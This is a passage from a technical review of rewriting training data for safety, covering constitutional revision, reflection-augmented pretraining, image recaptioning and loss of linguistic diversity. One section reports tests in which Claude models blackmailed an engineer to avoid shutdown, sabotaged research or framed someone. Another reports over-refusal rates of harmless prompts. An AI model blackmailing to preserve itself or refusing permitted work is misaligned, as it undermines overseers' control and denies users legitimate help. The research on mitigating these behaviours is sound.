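In a less favourable outside test, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. Replacing SafeLM's chat training with the paper's own lowered the figure to 17.3%, though more attacks then succeeded. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from the chat training rather than the rewritten corpus.

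### Revising answers under a constitution

In the pipeline above, the values are scattered through the rewriter's prompts. A constitution collects them in one document that people can read and criticise. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced this approach at Anthropic to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. It works in four steps:

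1. **Draft.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to provoke harm. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. **Critique.** The model reads a principle from the constitution and looks for ways in which its answer breaks it. Here it notes that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. **Revision.** The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique. The app disappears, and the new answer advises against the idea and mentions legal trouble.
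4. **Training.** The developer pairs the original request with the revised answer and fine-tunes a pretrained model on the pair.

The second and third steps can repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The team made four revisions for each of 182,831 harmful requests, or about 730,000 revised answers in total. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. A later stage of reinforcement learning used the constitution to choose between pairs of answers.

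The first revision usually removed most of the harm. With each further revision, harmlessness scores from models trained on human ratings rose, but helpfulness scores fell. Using more principles did not clearly change the harmlessness scores. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, but the revisions were still generally an improvement. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first, so critiques do not reliably show why the text changed. After too much reinforcement learning, some models became harsh or used stock phrases, such as telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". These were 2022 models, and newer ones probably write better critiques.

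This loop revises a model's own draft, so the revision doesn't need to preserve the draft's content. A revision of bad advice about wifi, for example, can discard everything except the topic. If a developer uses the same loop on a web page, the page may contain facts worth keeping, but a principle about harm doesn't require the rewriter to keep them.

### Rewriting Claude's advice

Anthropic has since published direct evidence that a rewriting step can have a large effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests where the model acts on its own and has a reason to cheat. In one test the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and in others it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

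Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaves well in similar situations, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they then used instructions that led the model to discuss its values while making the same good choices, the rate fell to about 3%. The examples evidently have to include good reasons for the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

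The most efficient dataset looked quite different from the tests. In it, a user describes an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the user has to make the decision, not the model. To produce each example, one copy of Claude invents the problem and improves the wording of the user's message. Claude is then instructed to follow the constitution and drafts a reply. A new copy reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the reply to fit that section better.

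Training on just 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Without the final rewrite the rate was 19%, so the rewrite accounts for about 18 points of the 21-point reduction. Leaving out the improvement to the user's message raised the rate only to 2%. The rewrite's effect is striking because the drafts already came from a capable model instructed to follow the constitution. But the experiment removes the rewrite and the second look at the constitution together, so it doesn't show whether a second draft without the constitution would have worked as well.

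The team also had Claude write articles about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, then review and rewrite them. Training on many of these texts cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Claude's instructions forbid detailed claims about the outside world, because the model being trained might learn invented details as facts. They also ban names such as Chen, Sarah and Johnson, to reduce repetition. Because Claude was supposed to keep facts out, its success with the constitution is little evidence of whether rewriting can preserve a web page's information, as the rewriter in *Safety Pretraining* is supposed to do.

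Evidence conflicts on how long such values last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 generated documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of this compassion, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated chat examples. The document-trained model had also seen about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the document format may not explain the original gap. One likely reason the results differ is that Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the values in the documents, while ordinary chat examples did nothing to reinforce compassion for animals.

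### Adding reflections and keeping the source

A developer can add a constitution's values to a corpus without replacing any of it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (its method goes by the initials SPP) leaves each source document as it is and inserts a short comment in the voice of the assistant that the developer wants. Take the earlier sentence accusing the Marlovians of poisoning a well. An SPP corpus would still contain that sentence, followed perhaps by: "This blames a whole people for one event. I would want evidence, and I wouldn't hold their descendants responsible." (The example is invented.)

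The team scored 500 billion tokens of text with the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* and selected every document with a score of 3 or more, along with an equal amount of harmless text. The selection contained 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. For each one, the team gave the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B only the text before a randomly chosen insertion point. The model then wrote a reflection guided by the constitution, citing its articles where relevant. The reflections average 53 tokens and add about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55%, to the corpus, compared with the 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining*.

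A marker separates each reflection from the source, so a developer can see what the rewriting model added and remove it later. As with tagging, the trained model still learns the harmful text.

To test whether timing matters, the team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with reflections throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, in both, or not at all. The early and late versions learned from the same tokens. When the reflections returned in the final stage, the model saw the surrounding documents as context but was not trained to predict those documents again. All the models then had the same chat training.

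Early reflections changed the model's values more than late ones did. On moral dilemmas not covered in training, the model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections. It also followed the constitution more closely and ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the model with late reflections ranked learning and creativity highest. Late reflections made the model at least as resistant to attacks as early ones did.

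The margin on the dilemmas was much smaller, about 4 points, in an experiment with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The team takes this as a sign that small experiments underestimate the benefit. That may be right, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The dilemma scores come from the probabilities the model assigned to two options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. These scores don't show what a model would do as an agent.

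Smaller models trained with third-person reflections or plain summaries of the document followed the constitution about as well as those trained without reflections. Adding reflections only to harmful documents, or only to harmless ones, also made them less effective.

### The need for matching chat training

The benefits of SPP depend on the training that follows pretraining. For the main results, the team used 300,000 conversations in which the same Qwen model answered in the same reflective voice and under the same constitution. When they replaced these answers with the ordinary ones from existing datasets, the special advantage that early reflections gave on the moral dilemmas largely disappeared. Resistance to attacks and knowledge of the constitution depended much less on whether the later training matched the pretraining. The team's explanation is that pretraining teaches the model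 a character, and later training has to connect that character to the assistant.

To test whether the model learned about the constitution only from the matching conversations, the team removed every conversation that cited a particular article and trained again. A model without reflections never cited that article, but the model with early reflections still cited it 21% as often as usual. So at least some of what it learned about the constitution came from pretraining.

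Further training weakened the protection against attacks. After training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the attack success rate on one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples restored the protection. Early reflections kept their lead on values. These results are less encouraging than those in *Safety Pretraining*, where models with pretraining interventions stayed fairly safe after fine-tuning on maths. The teams used different methods, attacks and fine-tuning data, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a developer shouldn't assume that safety learned in pretraining will survive later training.

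### Rewriting compared with annotation

No published study seems to have tested, on equal data, whether it is better to rewrite a harmful document or to keep it and add a tag or a comment.

The closest comparison, between SPP and SafeLM, is far from equal because SafeLM was pretrained on ten times as many tokens as the small SPP models in the comparison. SafeLM's training also combined rewriting with refusals, moral lessons and tags. More attacks succeeded against the SPP models, but these models refused only 13.6% to 17.2% of harmless prompts, about half SafeLM's rate. They also followed the SPP constitution better, as expected, since SafeLM was never trained on it.

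Each of the other experiments leaves out part of the comparison. Maini and colleagues added tags to a corpus that already contained rewrites. Sam and colleagues trained models with and without tags, but never with tags alone. Tan and colleagues compared rewritten text with the original and had no annotated version.

A fair test would start from one set of harmful documents and produce a rewritten, a tagged and an annotated copy of each. It would also control for length, because a rewrite replaces the tokens of its source while a reflection adds to them. Later training is harder to equalise, because SPP needs chat data that match its reflections and tags need SafeBeam to have their full effect. Giving every model the same later training and decoding would therefore put some methods at a disadvantage. The test would have to try each corpus both with the same later training as the others and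 with the training and decoding that suit it best.

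## Replacing image captions with generated ones

The rewriters described so far all take the original text as input, but a captioning model usually works from the image alone. Replacing a caption this way can remove insults and private names more thoroughly than paraphrasing, because the model never receives them and so can't copy them. For the same reason, it also loses everything else in the original caption that the image doesn't show.

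### Why developers replace web captions

Most large collections of images with text come from web pages, and the text is usually the alt text, which a page's author writes for people who can't see the image. Much of this text doesn't describe the image. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) shows a random sample of weak image-text pairs, whose original captions include "image8.JPG", "hair oil" and "productivity, productivity, productivity".

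The older remedy was to filter such pairs out with CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into embeddings and places matching ones close together. Developers kept the pairs with the highest similarity and discarded the rest, often 60% to 90% of the collection, including many good images with useless text. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to rescue those images by generating new captions for them. *Recycling the Web*, which has the same first author, later took a similar approach to discarded web pages. The new captions matched the images better, with an average similarity of 0.251 compared with 0.208 for the web text.

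### What the captioning model sees

A captioning model typically receives the pixels and a short instruction. *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025) shrank its images to 256 pixels before captioning to save computation, and asked for a description of the objects and the scene. In the earlier notation, the rewriter's distribution π(y | x) becomes π(y | v), where v is the image alone. Two photographs that look the same will get the same kind of caption, even if one shows Lagos in 1998 and the other Lima in 2015. Any name, date or place in the new caption must come from something visible or from what the model learned from similar images.

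*CAPSFUSION* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a news photograph from a concert. Its original caption identifies the performer as Justin Timberlake and the event as the Pilgrimage Music Festival in Franklin, Tennessee, on 23 September 2017.

| Fact in the original caption | Could a captioning model recover it from the image? |
|---|---|
| Someone is performing | Yes |
| The performer is Justin Timberlake | Only if the model recognises the face |
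| The event is the Pilgrimage Music Festival | Only if a sign or banner shows the name |
| The place is Franklin, Tennessee | Hardly ever, unless something in view identifies the town |
| The date is 23 September 2017 | No |

A careful captioning model might write "a man sings on a stage". That is accurate, but a model trained on this caption does not learn to connect the man's face with his name.

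Some captioning models leave out names even when they could supply them. In the widely used training set Conceptual Captions, general categories replaced specific names, so the concert caption became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". Yu and colleagues argue that captioning models learned this generic style from such datasets.

Other models supply missing details from memory and get them wrong. In the random sample from Nguyen and colleagues, the original text for a photograph of a house was a street address, and one model's caption gave a different address in Palm Beach. The original text for another photograph was only the word "lutz". One model captioned it as a film star at a press conference during the 2011 Toronto film festival, while others described a man in a suit or a man on a chair.

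A generated caption can also leave out the whole point of a picture. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) includes a photograph originally captioned "Blood Donor Cats". The generated caption describes a cat with a white nose looking up.

### Gains that shrink as the dataset grows

Nguyen and colleagues tested generated captions on pools of 12.8 million, 128 million and 1.28 billion image–text pairs. They generated the captions with BLIP2 and trained CLIP models on the original captions, the generated ones or a mixture. The table gives the best accuracy for each of the three on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

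| Pool size | Original captions | Generated captions | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 5.1% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 128 million | 29.7% | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| 1.28 billion | 63.1% | 53.3% | 64.3% |

Generated captions alone work best with the smallest pool. With the largest pool, they score almost ten points below well-filtered web text, and mixing them in adds only 1.2 points. Generated captions still help at every pool size with retrieval, the task of matching images to descriptions.

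Nguyen and colleagues suggest that generated captions have limited variety. As they sampled more captions, the number of different nouns and three-word sequences grew more slowly in generated text than in web text. They also suggest that image quality matters more in a large pool, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

Another of their results does support the claim about variety. They compared two versions of a captioning model called CoCa, one of which had extra training on COCO, a set of images with tidy human captions. The extra training raised its score on a captioning benchmark from 0.4 to 106.5. But the number of different three-word sequences in a million captions fell from 4.45 million to 1.81 million, and the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model trained on the captions fell from 32.1% to 25.2%. Retrieval improved, but a developer who chose a captioning model by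 its benchmark score would have picked the worse one for recognising objects.

These were short captions from 2023 models. Current models write much longer ones, so the size at which the gains fade has probably changed.

### Lost world knowledge and merged captions

Yu and colleagues found a similar limit in models that describe images and answer questions about them. They trained the same model on the same images with original captions, generated captions, or captions that merged the two. The scores below are for describing COCO images, and higher is better.

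| Training pairs | Original | Generated | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 75.1 | 102.5 | 107.7 |
| 50 million | 81.0 | 100.9 | 112.4 |
| 100 million | 85.5 | 96.9 | 115.7 |

Models trained on generated captions improve quickly at first, but their performance levels off at about 30 million image-caption pairs and then declines. On SEED-Bench, a broader set of questions about images, the model trained on generated captions scored 43.2%, while the model trained on web text scored 48.7%.

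The claim about world knowledge has weaker support. Yu and colleagues show examples in which the model trained on web text names a celebrity, a book's author or the location of an event, while the model trained on generated captions mentions only general things such as a person or a place. The examples are convincing, but the paper doesn't report how often this happens.

Their remedy, CapsFusion, has four steps:

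1. A captioning model describes the image.
2. ChatGPT merges this description with the original web caption, under instructions to keep the real-world details of the original and the clean sentence structure of the description.
3. The team fine-tunes Llama 2, an open language model, on a million of these merged captions.
4. The fine-tuned model merges the captions for about 128 million images, which took 12 days on 128 graphics processors.

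In a human comparison of 100 captions, the fine-tuned model matched or beat ChatGPT on 80. The merged captions also raised the SEED-Bench score to 49.8%. On questions that require reading text in an image, however, they recovered only part of the loss. The score was 34.1% with web captions, 12.9% with generated captions and 20.0% with merged ones.

The merging model receives the web caption and the generated caption, but not the image. If the web caption belongs to a different picture, or the generated caption describes something that isn't in the image, the merging model can detect a contradiction but can't check which caption is right. Merging also loses some of the safety benefit of recaptioning, because an instruction to keep real-world details applies to a private person's name as well as a singer's. A developer would need to filter the original captions or tell the merging model which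 details to drop.

### Captions with fewer invented details

A caption can leave out things that are in the image or include things that aren't. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) compares these two errors in captions used to train image generators. It finds that both matter, but that accuracy has more effect than completeness on how well the generated images match their prompts. Longer captions are harder to keep accurate because each added detail could be invented.

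*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2025) measured how often captions contain invented details. GPT-4o split each caption into separate visual details and judged whether each one was in the image. Only 29.7% of 1,000 captions sampled from Recap-DataComp-1B, an earlier dataset, were free of invented details. When the team's own model captioned the same images, the share rose to 73.3%, with almost as many details per caption.

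The share of clean captions can be misleading, because short captions contain fewer details that could be wrong. CapsFusion's captions do well on this measure, at 72.3%, but they average only 2.6 details each, and 14% of those details are invented. On the same images, captions from Zhang and colleagues' model average 6.9 details, of which 5.4% are invented.

Hunyuan-Recap100M is a dataset of 100 million image captions written by a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model. The fine-tuning began with 43,408 detailed captions that GPT-4o wrote and that passed human review. The tuned model then wrote eight captions for each of many images, a separate critic picked the best and the worst, and the developers trained the model to prefer the best. When progress stalled, they collected new pairs from the improved model and continued. By GPT-4o's count, 77.9% of the dataset's captions are free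 of invented details, which leaves about 22 million with at least one. The true number may be higher, because GPT-4o also wrote the first training examples and could miss the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

The prompt for those first examples includes the image's original title and an instruction for GPT-4o to add a name or place from the title only if the image supports it. Under this rule, the caption for the concert photograph might keep the singer's name but would omit the date. The rule prevents many false captions, but it excludes true facts that aren't visible in the image along with invented ones.

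Even so, models seem to learn more about the world from newer models' captions than from the ones Yu and colleagues studied. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 20 million generated captions or 20 million web captions for images from the same set, then tested them on 1,197 images in 20 categories. The generated captions raised scores from 36.8 to 45.3 on landmarks, from 22.7 to 27.1 on celebrities and from 31.0 to 35.2 on history. Captions from Qwen2-VL-7B before its extra training against invention contained more invented details, yet they gave a higher celebrity score of 34.5. That training may have made the model less likely to name people, but with only about 60 images per category, the difference could also be chance.

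### Caption length and style

Brack and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of how captions affect an image generator. They continued training an early version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on one million images. Every run used the same images in the same order, and only the captions changed. They then generated more than 40,000 images with each resulting model, using prompts of four lengths.

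Long, accurate captions made the model better at following prompts. On a separate benchmark, its score rose from 0.602 with web captions to 0.658 with generated captions of up to 60 words. But the model trained on noisy web captions produced the most attractive images. Given a short prompt, the model trained on long captions tended to produce bland, similar images with grey backgrounds. Its training captions had described every part of each image, so it made the most generic choice for anything the prompt left out.

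Randomly varying caption length largely fixed this. The benchmark score stayed at 0.650, short prompts produced more attractive images, and the loss of variety was smaller. Varying the style did not work as well. When captions imitated 20 characters, such as a poet, a chef and a biologist, the score fell to 0.631.

In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when they trained an image generator from scratch. On GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in an image, a model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 with the original short prompts. Repeating each prompt 12 times raised the score to 0.49, although it added no information. Using a language model to expand each prompt into a paragraph instead raised it to 0.73. A model trained only on short captions scored 0.47 with the original prompts and 0.60 with expanded ones.

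The best result therefore needs a second rewriter, which changes the user's prompt to look like the training captions. That rewriter adds details the user didn't ask for, so its own tendencies also affect the image.

### Several captions and several captioning models

Writing several captions for each image is another way to add variety. Zeng and colleagues cut a dataset from 13.7 million images to 0.4 million and lost only a little performance, with a smaller loss when each image had five captions. The extra captions helped most when images were scarce. For the final model, they wrote five captions per image for eight of their eleven datasets. But Brack and colleagues saw no benefit from showing a different caption on each pass through the data, even with only 66,000 images. They started from a model that could already generate images and trained it only briefly, which may explain the difference.

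Several captions from one model may vary in wording but will often miss the same things. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) therefore used four captioning models for its open dataset of 103.8 million images, one for short captions and three for long ones. Captioning took about 79% of the 175,000 processor-hours that the dataset required.

To test whether mixing captions from different models helps, Aubin and colleagues trained small generators on ImageNet pictures with captions from one of four models or from all four. They measured image quality by FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). The generator trained on captions from ShareGPT4V, the most verbose of the four models, scored 5.2. The other three single-model generators scored between 7.3 and 7.5, and the one trained on the mixture did worst, at 8.0. They favour the mixture because its generator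 was best at matching images to prompts. But prompts from real users would have been a fairer test, because the test prompts came equally from all four captioning models and only the mixture's generator had been trained on all four styles.

A mixture also can't supply a fact that none of the models can get from the image. One photograph in MONET shows a chess set. According to the original caption, an artist designed it in 1920 from objects found in the studio. All four generated captions describe the board and pieces, but none includes the date or how the set was made.

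### Effects on gender and race

Changing captions can change how a model treats groups of people, even if the images stay the same. Brack and colleagues had their models generate people in 150 occupations and used a classifier to estimate the share who looked male. In the training images this share was about 68%, but the original web captions referred to men only about 41% of the time. The generated captions closely matched the images.

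Before the extra training, about 52% of the people the model generated looked male. This rose to about 62% after training on web captions and about 70% after training on generated captions. The generated captions were more accurate, which seems to have led the model to learn more of the imbalance in the images. This is a bad result for a developer who wants balanced output, even though no caption was wrong.

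The captions don't fully determine the result. The model trained on web captions also produced more men, even though those captions mentioned men less than half the time. For psychologists, fewer than 30% of the training images and captions showed or mentioned men, yet about 80% of the generated psychologists looked male. Brack and colleagues think this is because the occupation was rare in the data.

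In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues report a shift in the other direction for CLIP models tested on FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by race. With generated captions, accuracy on women's faces rose in all seven racial groups, for example from 20.3% to 36.9% for Black women and from 56.8% to 78.4% for East Asian women. Overall accuracy also rose in every group. The researchers present the result as an improvement for the disadvantaged group.

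But accuracy on men's faces fell in every group. It fell by 17 points for East Asian men, and the model became less accurate on them than on East Asian women. It looks as though the model trained on web text labelled too many faces as male, and that training on generated captions made "female" a more common answer. The two studies used different captioning models and tested different abilities, so they don't show that generated captions favour either gender. A developer has to measure the effect for each new set of captions.

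### Recaptioning for safety

Recaptioning cleans the text but leaves the image in the training data. An accurate caption for a violent photograph still describes violence, while a bland one teaches the model to associate the image with harmless words. Aubin and colleagues therefore removed about 2.5 million images in a separate safety step before captioning the rest.

A captioning model may also leave out intimate but harmless details. One family photograph in MONET came with the caption "A baby nurses while dad and brother look on". The four generated captions mention affection, glasses and soft lighting, but none mentions nursing. The captions alone don't show whether the models failed to recognize the nursing or had learned to avoid the subject.

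Safe-CLIP, a method from 2024, uses generated captions differently, to make CLIP itself safer. A language model writes an unsafe counterpart to each ordinary caption, and an image generator makes pictures to match the unsafe captions. The developers then fine-tune CLIP to move each unsafe caption or image towards its safe counterpart in the embedding space, while keeping safe material roughly where it was. A search engine or image generator that relies on the fine-tuned CLIP should treat an unsafe request much like the safe version.

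This depends on the two captions in a pair describing nearly the same scene. If the language model changes the setting or the people as well as adding harm, the training pulls the unsafe caption towards something unrelated and disturbs what CLIP has learned. SafeR-CLIP, a follow-up from 2025, found that many of the pairs were poorly matched in this way. It redirects each unsafe caption to the safe one closest in meaning, even if the two were not originally paired. In the formal setup, this means choosing the safe text with the smallest Δ. But it measures closeness with embeddings, and the rephrased tweets discussed earlier kept very similar embeddings even when the position they expressed had changed.

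## How rewriting narrows and shifts the text a model learns from

Rewriting can make text less varied because each rewrite moves a little towards the rewriting model's usual style. Generated captions show a similar loss, as they are less varied than the web text they replace.

### The distribution of the rewritten corpus

Let p(x) be the share of the original corpus that consists of document x, and let g(y | x) be the probability that the rewriter turns x into y. The share of y in the rewritten corpus is then

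q(y) = Σₓ p(x) × g(y | x).

The expected frequency of a rewrite y is the sum, over all source documents, of each document's share of the corpus multiplied by the chance that it becomes y.

The same calculation works for types of document. Suppose 10% of the posts in a corpus are angry, and the rewriter calms nine out of ten angry posts and never makes a calm post angry. The share of angry posts becomes 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0, or 1%. A developer may want that reduction, but the calculation also applies to everything else the rewriter changes, such as slang, spelling and sentence length.

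The formula allows for two kinds of loss. First, many different sources can produce nearly the same rewrite. For example, a hundred differently worded complaints could all become "The delivery was late." Second, if the rewriter never uses a certain word, q is zero for every text containing it, however often the word appeared in the sources.

### A model of one style feature

A simple model shows how this affects unusual documents. It is only an illustration, with round numbers that make the arithmetic easy.

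Take a feature of style that one can score, such as informality. If a source document has the score x, let its rewrite have the score

y = m + a(x − m) + noise.

Here m is the score that the rewriter tends towards, and a is the fraction of the source's distance from m that remains after rewriting. With a = 1 the rewriter keeps the source's style, and with a = 0 every document ends up near m. The noise is random variation with an average of zero and a standard deviation of t. If the source scores have a standard deviation of s, and the noise doesn't depend on x, the variance of the rewritten scores is

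a²s² + t².

If s = 10, a = 0.7 and t = 3, the variance falls from 100 to 49 + 9 = 58. If the scores also follow a bell curve centred on m, the share of documents more than 20 points above the mean falls from about 2.3% to 0.4%. So a 42% fall in variance reduces the number of very informal documents by about 80%.

The table adds some other cases. The last two columns count documents more than 20 points above or below the original mean.

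| What the developer rewrites | Change in mean | Variance | Far above | Far below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Everything | 0 | 58 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Everything, with m 10 points above the original mean | +3 | 58 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| A random third | 0 | 86 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| The third with the highest scores | −1.1 | 77 | 0.4% | 2.3% |

When the rewriter's usual style differs from the corpus average, rewriting shifts the whole distribution and removes much more of one tail than the other. Rewriting a random third of the documents does limited damage because two thirds of the unusual ones stay unchanged. But rewriting the highest-scoring third removes as much of the upper tail as rewriting everything, because that third contains the whole upper tail. Safety rewriting is closest to this last case, since a filter selects the documents. If the filter tends to flag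 informal text, a developer can rewrite a small part of the corpus and still lose most of its very informal documents.

Rewriting doesn't have to reduce the variance. With a = 0.7, raising t to about 7.1 would bring it back to 100. About half of that variance would then be random variation from the rewriter, whereas all of it originally came from differences between the sources. A corpus can therefore look as varied as before and still contain less information about how different people write.

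### Narrower distributions and shorter tails

Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, looked for these effects in three kinds of English text: Wikipedia articles, news, and answers from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. They gave language models the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article, the first 180 words of a news story, or only the title of an ELI5 thread, and had them write the rest. They compared the results with the human originals on five measures, one of reading level and four of sentence structure.

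The Llama models' text varied less than the human text in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was the depth of sentence structure in ELI5. The human text had a long tail of unusually complex writing in 12 comparisons, and that tail shrank in nine of them. The averages usually moved too, but not always in the same direction. For example, Llama's Wikipedia articles were harder to read than the originals, while its ELI5 answers were easier.

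Ju and colleagues calculated reading level for whole articles, so differences in length may explain part of its narrower range. A longer article averages over more sentences, so its score tends to be less extreme, and Llama 2's Wikipedia articles averaged 821 words, compared with 442 for the originals. But the ELI5 answers were much shorter than the human text and still had a narrower range of reading levels. Sentence structure, which was measured one sentence at a time, also varied less.

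A model that continues an article has far more freedom than one that rewrites it, so these results probably overstate the effect of careful rewriting. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compares scientific abstracts with rephrased versions. Llama's versions had a perplexity of about 18, much lower than the originals. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose from at each step, so a low value means predictable text. Llama's sentences were also more even in length. LLaDA, a model that fills in words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, kept more of the original wording and used a richer vocabulary, but it also evened out sentence lengths. So the choice of rewriter affects which kinds of variety disappear.

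### Polishing human writing

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) provides the most direct evidence about rewriting. The team had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release, using neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They scored the complexity of the writing and calculated the variance of the scores for each set of texts.

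They report that rewriting reduced this variance by 21% to 50%. Their main table covers 12 combinations of model, instruction and source. The variance fell by a statistically significant amount in ten of them, although one of these falls, at about 18%, is slightly below the reported range. In another, the fall could be due to chance. In the last, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research abstracts, the variance rose by 23%. Rewriting therefore usually narrows the text, but not always. The 42% fall in the illustration above is within the range for real rewriters.

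The rewrites stayed close to their sources in meaning, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. These high scores are compatible with the fall in variance because each one compares a rewrite only with its own source. If every rewrite moves its document slightly closer to the average, all the scores can be high while the corpus becomes more uniform.

A similarity score also doesn't measure the direction of a change. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this with 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models and plotted all the versions on a two-dimensional map of embeddings. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions. The models'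 revisions were larger and went in much the same direction, towards a part of the map that contained no human essays. This happened even when the models were told to make only minimal edits.

The common direction matters because changes in random directions mostly cancel out. With 86 edits of equal size, the average essay would move as far as each essay does if the edits all pointed the same way, but only about a ninth as far if their directions were random.

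A two-dimensional map leaves out most of the information in an embedding, and the expert comments gave the models reason to change more than style. But the essays all have the same subject, so differences in topic can't hide differences in style and argument the way they might in a mixed corpus.

### Traces of the writer

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether a rewritten text still contains clues about its author. They trained classifiers on the original texts to predict the writers' known traits, including age, politics and personality, then applied the same classifiers to rewritten versions. The scores below are F1, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. The last column gives the share of the classifier's advantage over random guessing that disappeared.

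| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The team reports an average fall of 6 points, which is large for classifiers that weren't much better than guessing to begin with. They lost between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing for most traits, and nearly all of it for age. Some of the loss may have occurred only because the clues changed form. A classifier trained on rewritten text might find new ones, but the experiment doesn't test that.

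The errors were also systematic. After rewriting, the classifiers more often classified the authors as older, male or Democrats, and less often as highly empathetic. In the style model, m is some way from the average author. A language model trained on such text would get fewer examples of how young people or Republicans write, though the corpus would still contain their posts. Weaker traces also help privacy, because they make it harder to work out who wrote something.

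In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) looked at a subtler trace, the influence of a writer's native language on fluent academic English. They trained two classifiers to sort abstracts into eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Three language models then rewrote the test abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to fully improving fluency. No model classified abstracts that it had rewritten.

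For papers published up to 2015, the classifiers scored about 0.72 on the originals. After rewriting, the scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the rewriter and the classifier. With eight equally common groups, random guessing would be right about one time in eight, so the rewritten text still carries much of the signal.

The losses were uneven. After GPT-4o rewrote the older abstracts, one classifier recognised only 11% of the British ones, down from 56%. For Chinese authors the figure fell from 92% to 53%, but the classifier was right more often than before when it did choose Chinese, which suggests that the most distinctive features remained. It also labelled about twice as many abstracts American after rewriting, and nearly twice as many Korean. Utami and Sasano see a drift towards American English, but rewritten English may instead have features of its own that happen to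 resemble both groups' writing. The test was small, with 50 abstracts for each group and period, and the researchers inferred native language from authors' names and affiliations.

Some of the narrowing is already present in the source texts. On the original abstracts, the better classifier's accuracy fell from 73% for papers up to 2015 to 65% for 2016–2022 and 63% for 2023–2025. Only the first fall is clearly more than chance, and it coincides with the spread of neural machine translation. Sourati and colleagues found that writing complexity varied less in Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and that the variation in abstracts had already been falling. A developer who compares rewritten text with recent web pages may underestimate how much rewriting narrows the text, because software has already made some of those pages more alike.

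### Many topics, fewer styles

Other researchers report that rewritten corpora stay diverse. Jiang and colleagues, for example, found that their rewritten 4chan posts overlapped with one another barely more than the originals did. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a rewritten corpus can cover the same topics as the original in a narrower range of styles.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, measured both kinds of variety in the same rewritten text. They trained a small model, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, to rewrite documents, rewarding it for quality, faithfulness to the source, and text that a model trained on it could still learn from. To test whether rewrites kept their topic, they sorted 500 documents into eight clusters by embedding and checked whether each rewrite fell into the same cluster as its source. With their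 rewriter, 99.2% did, compared with 42.2% for the same model before this training.

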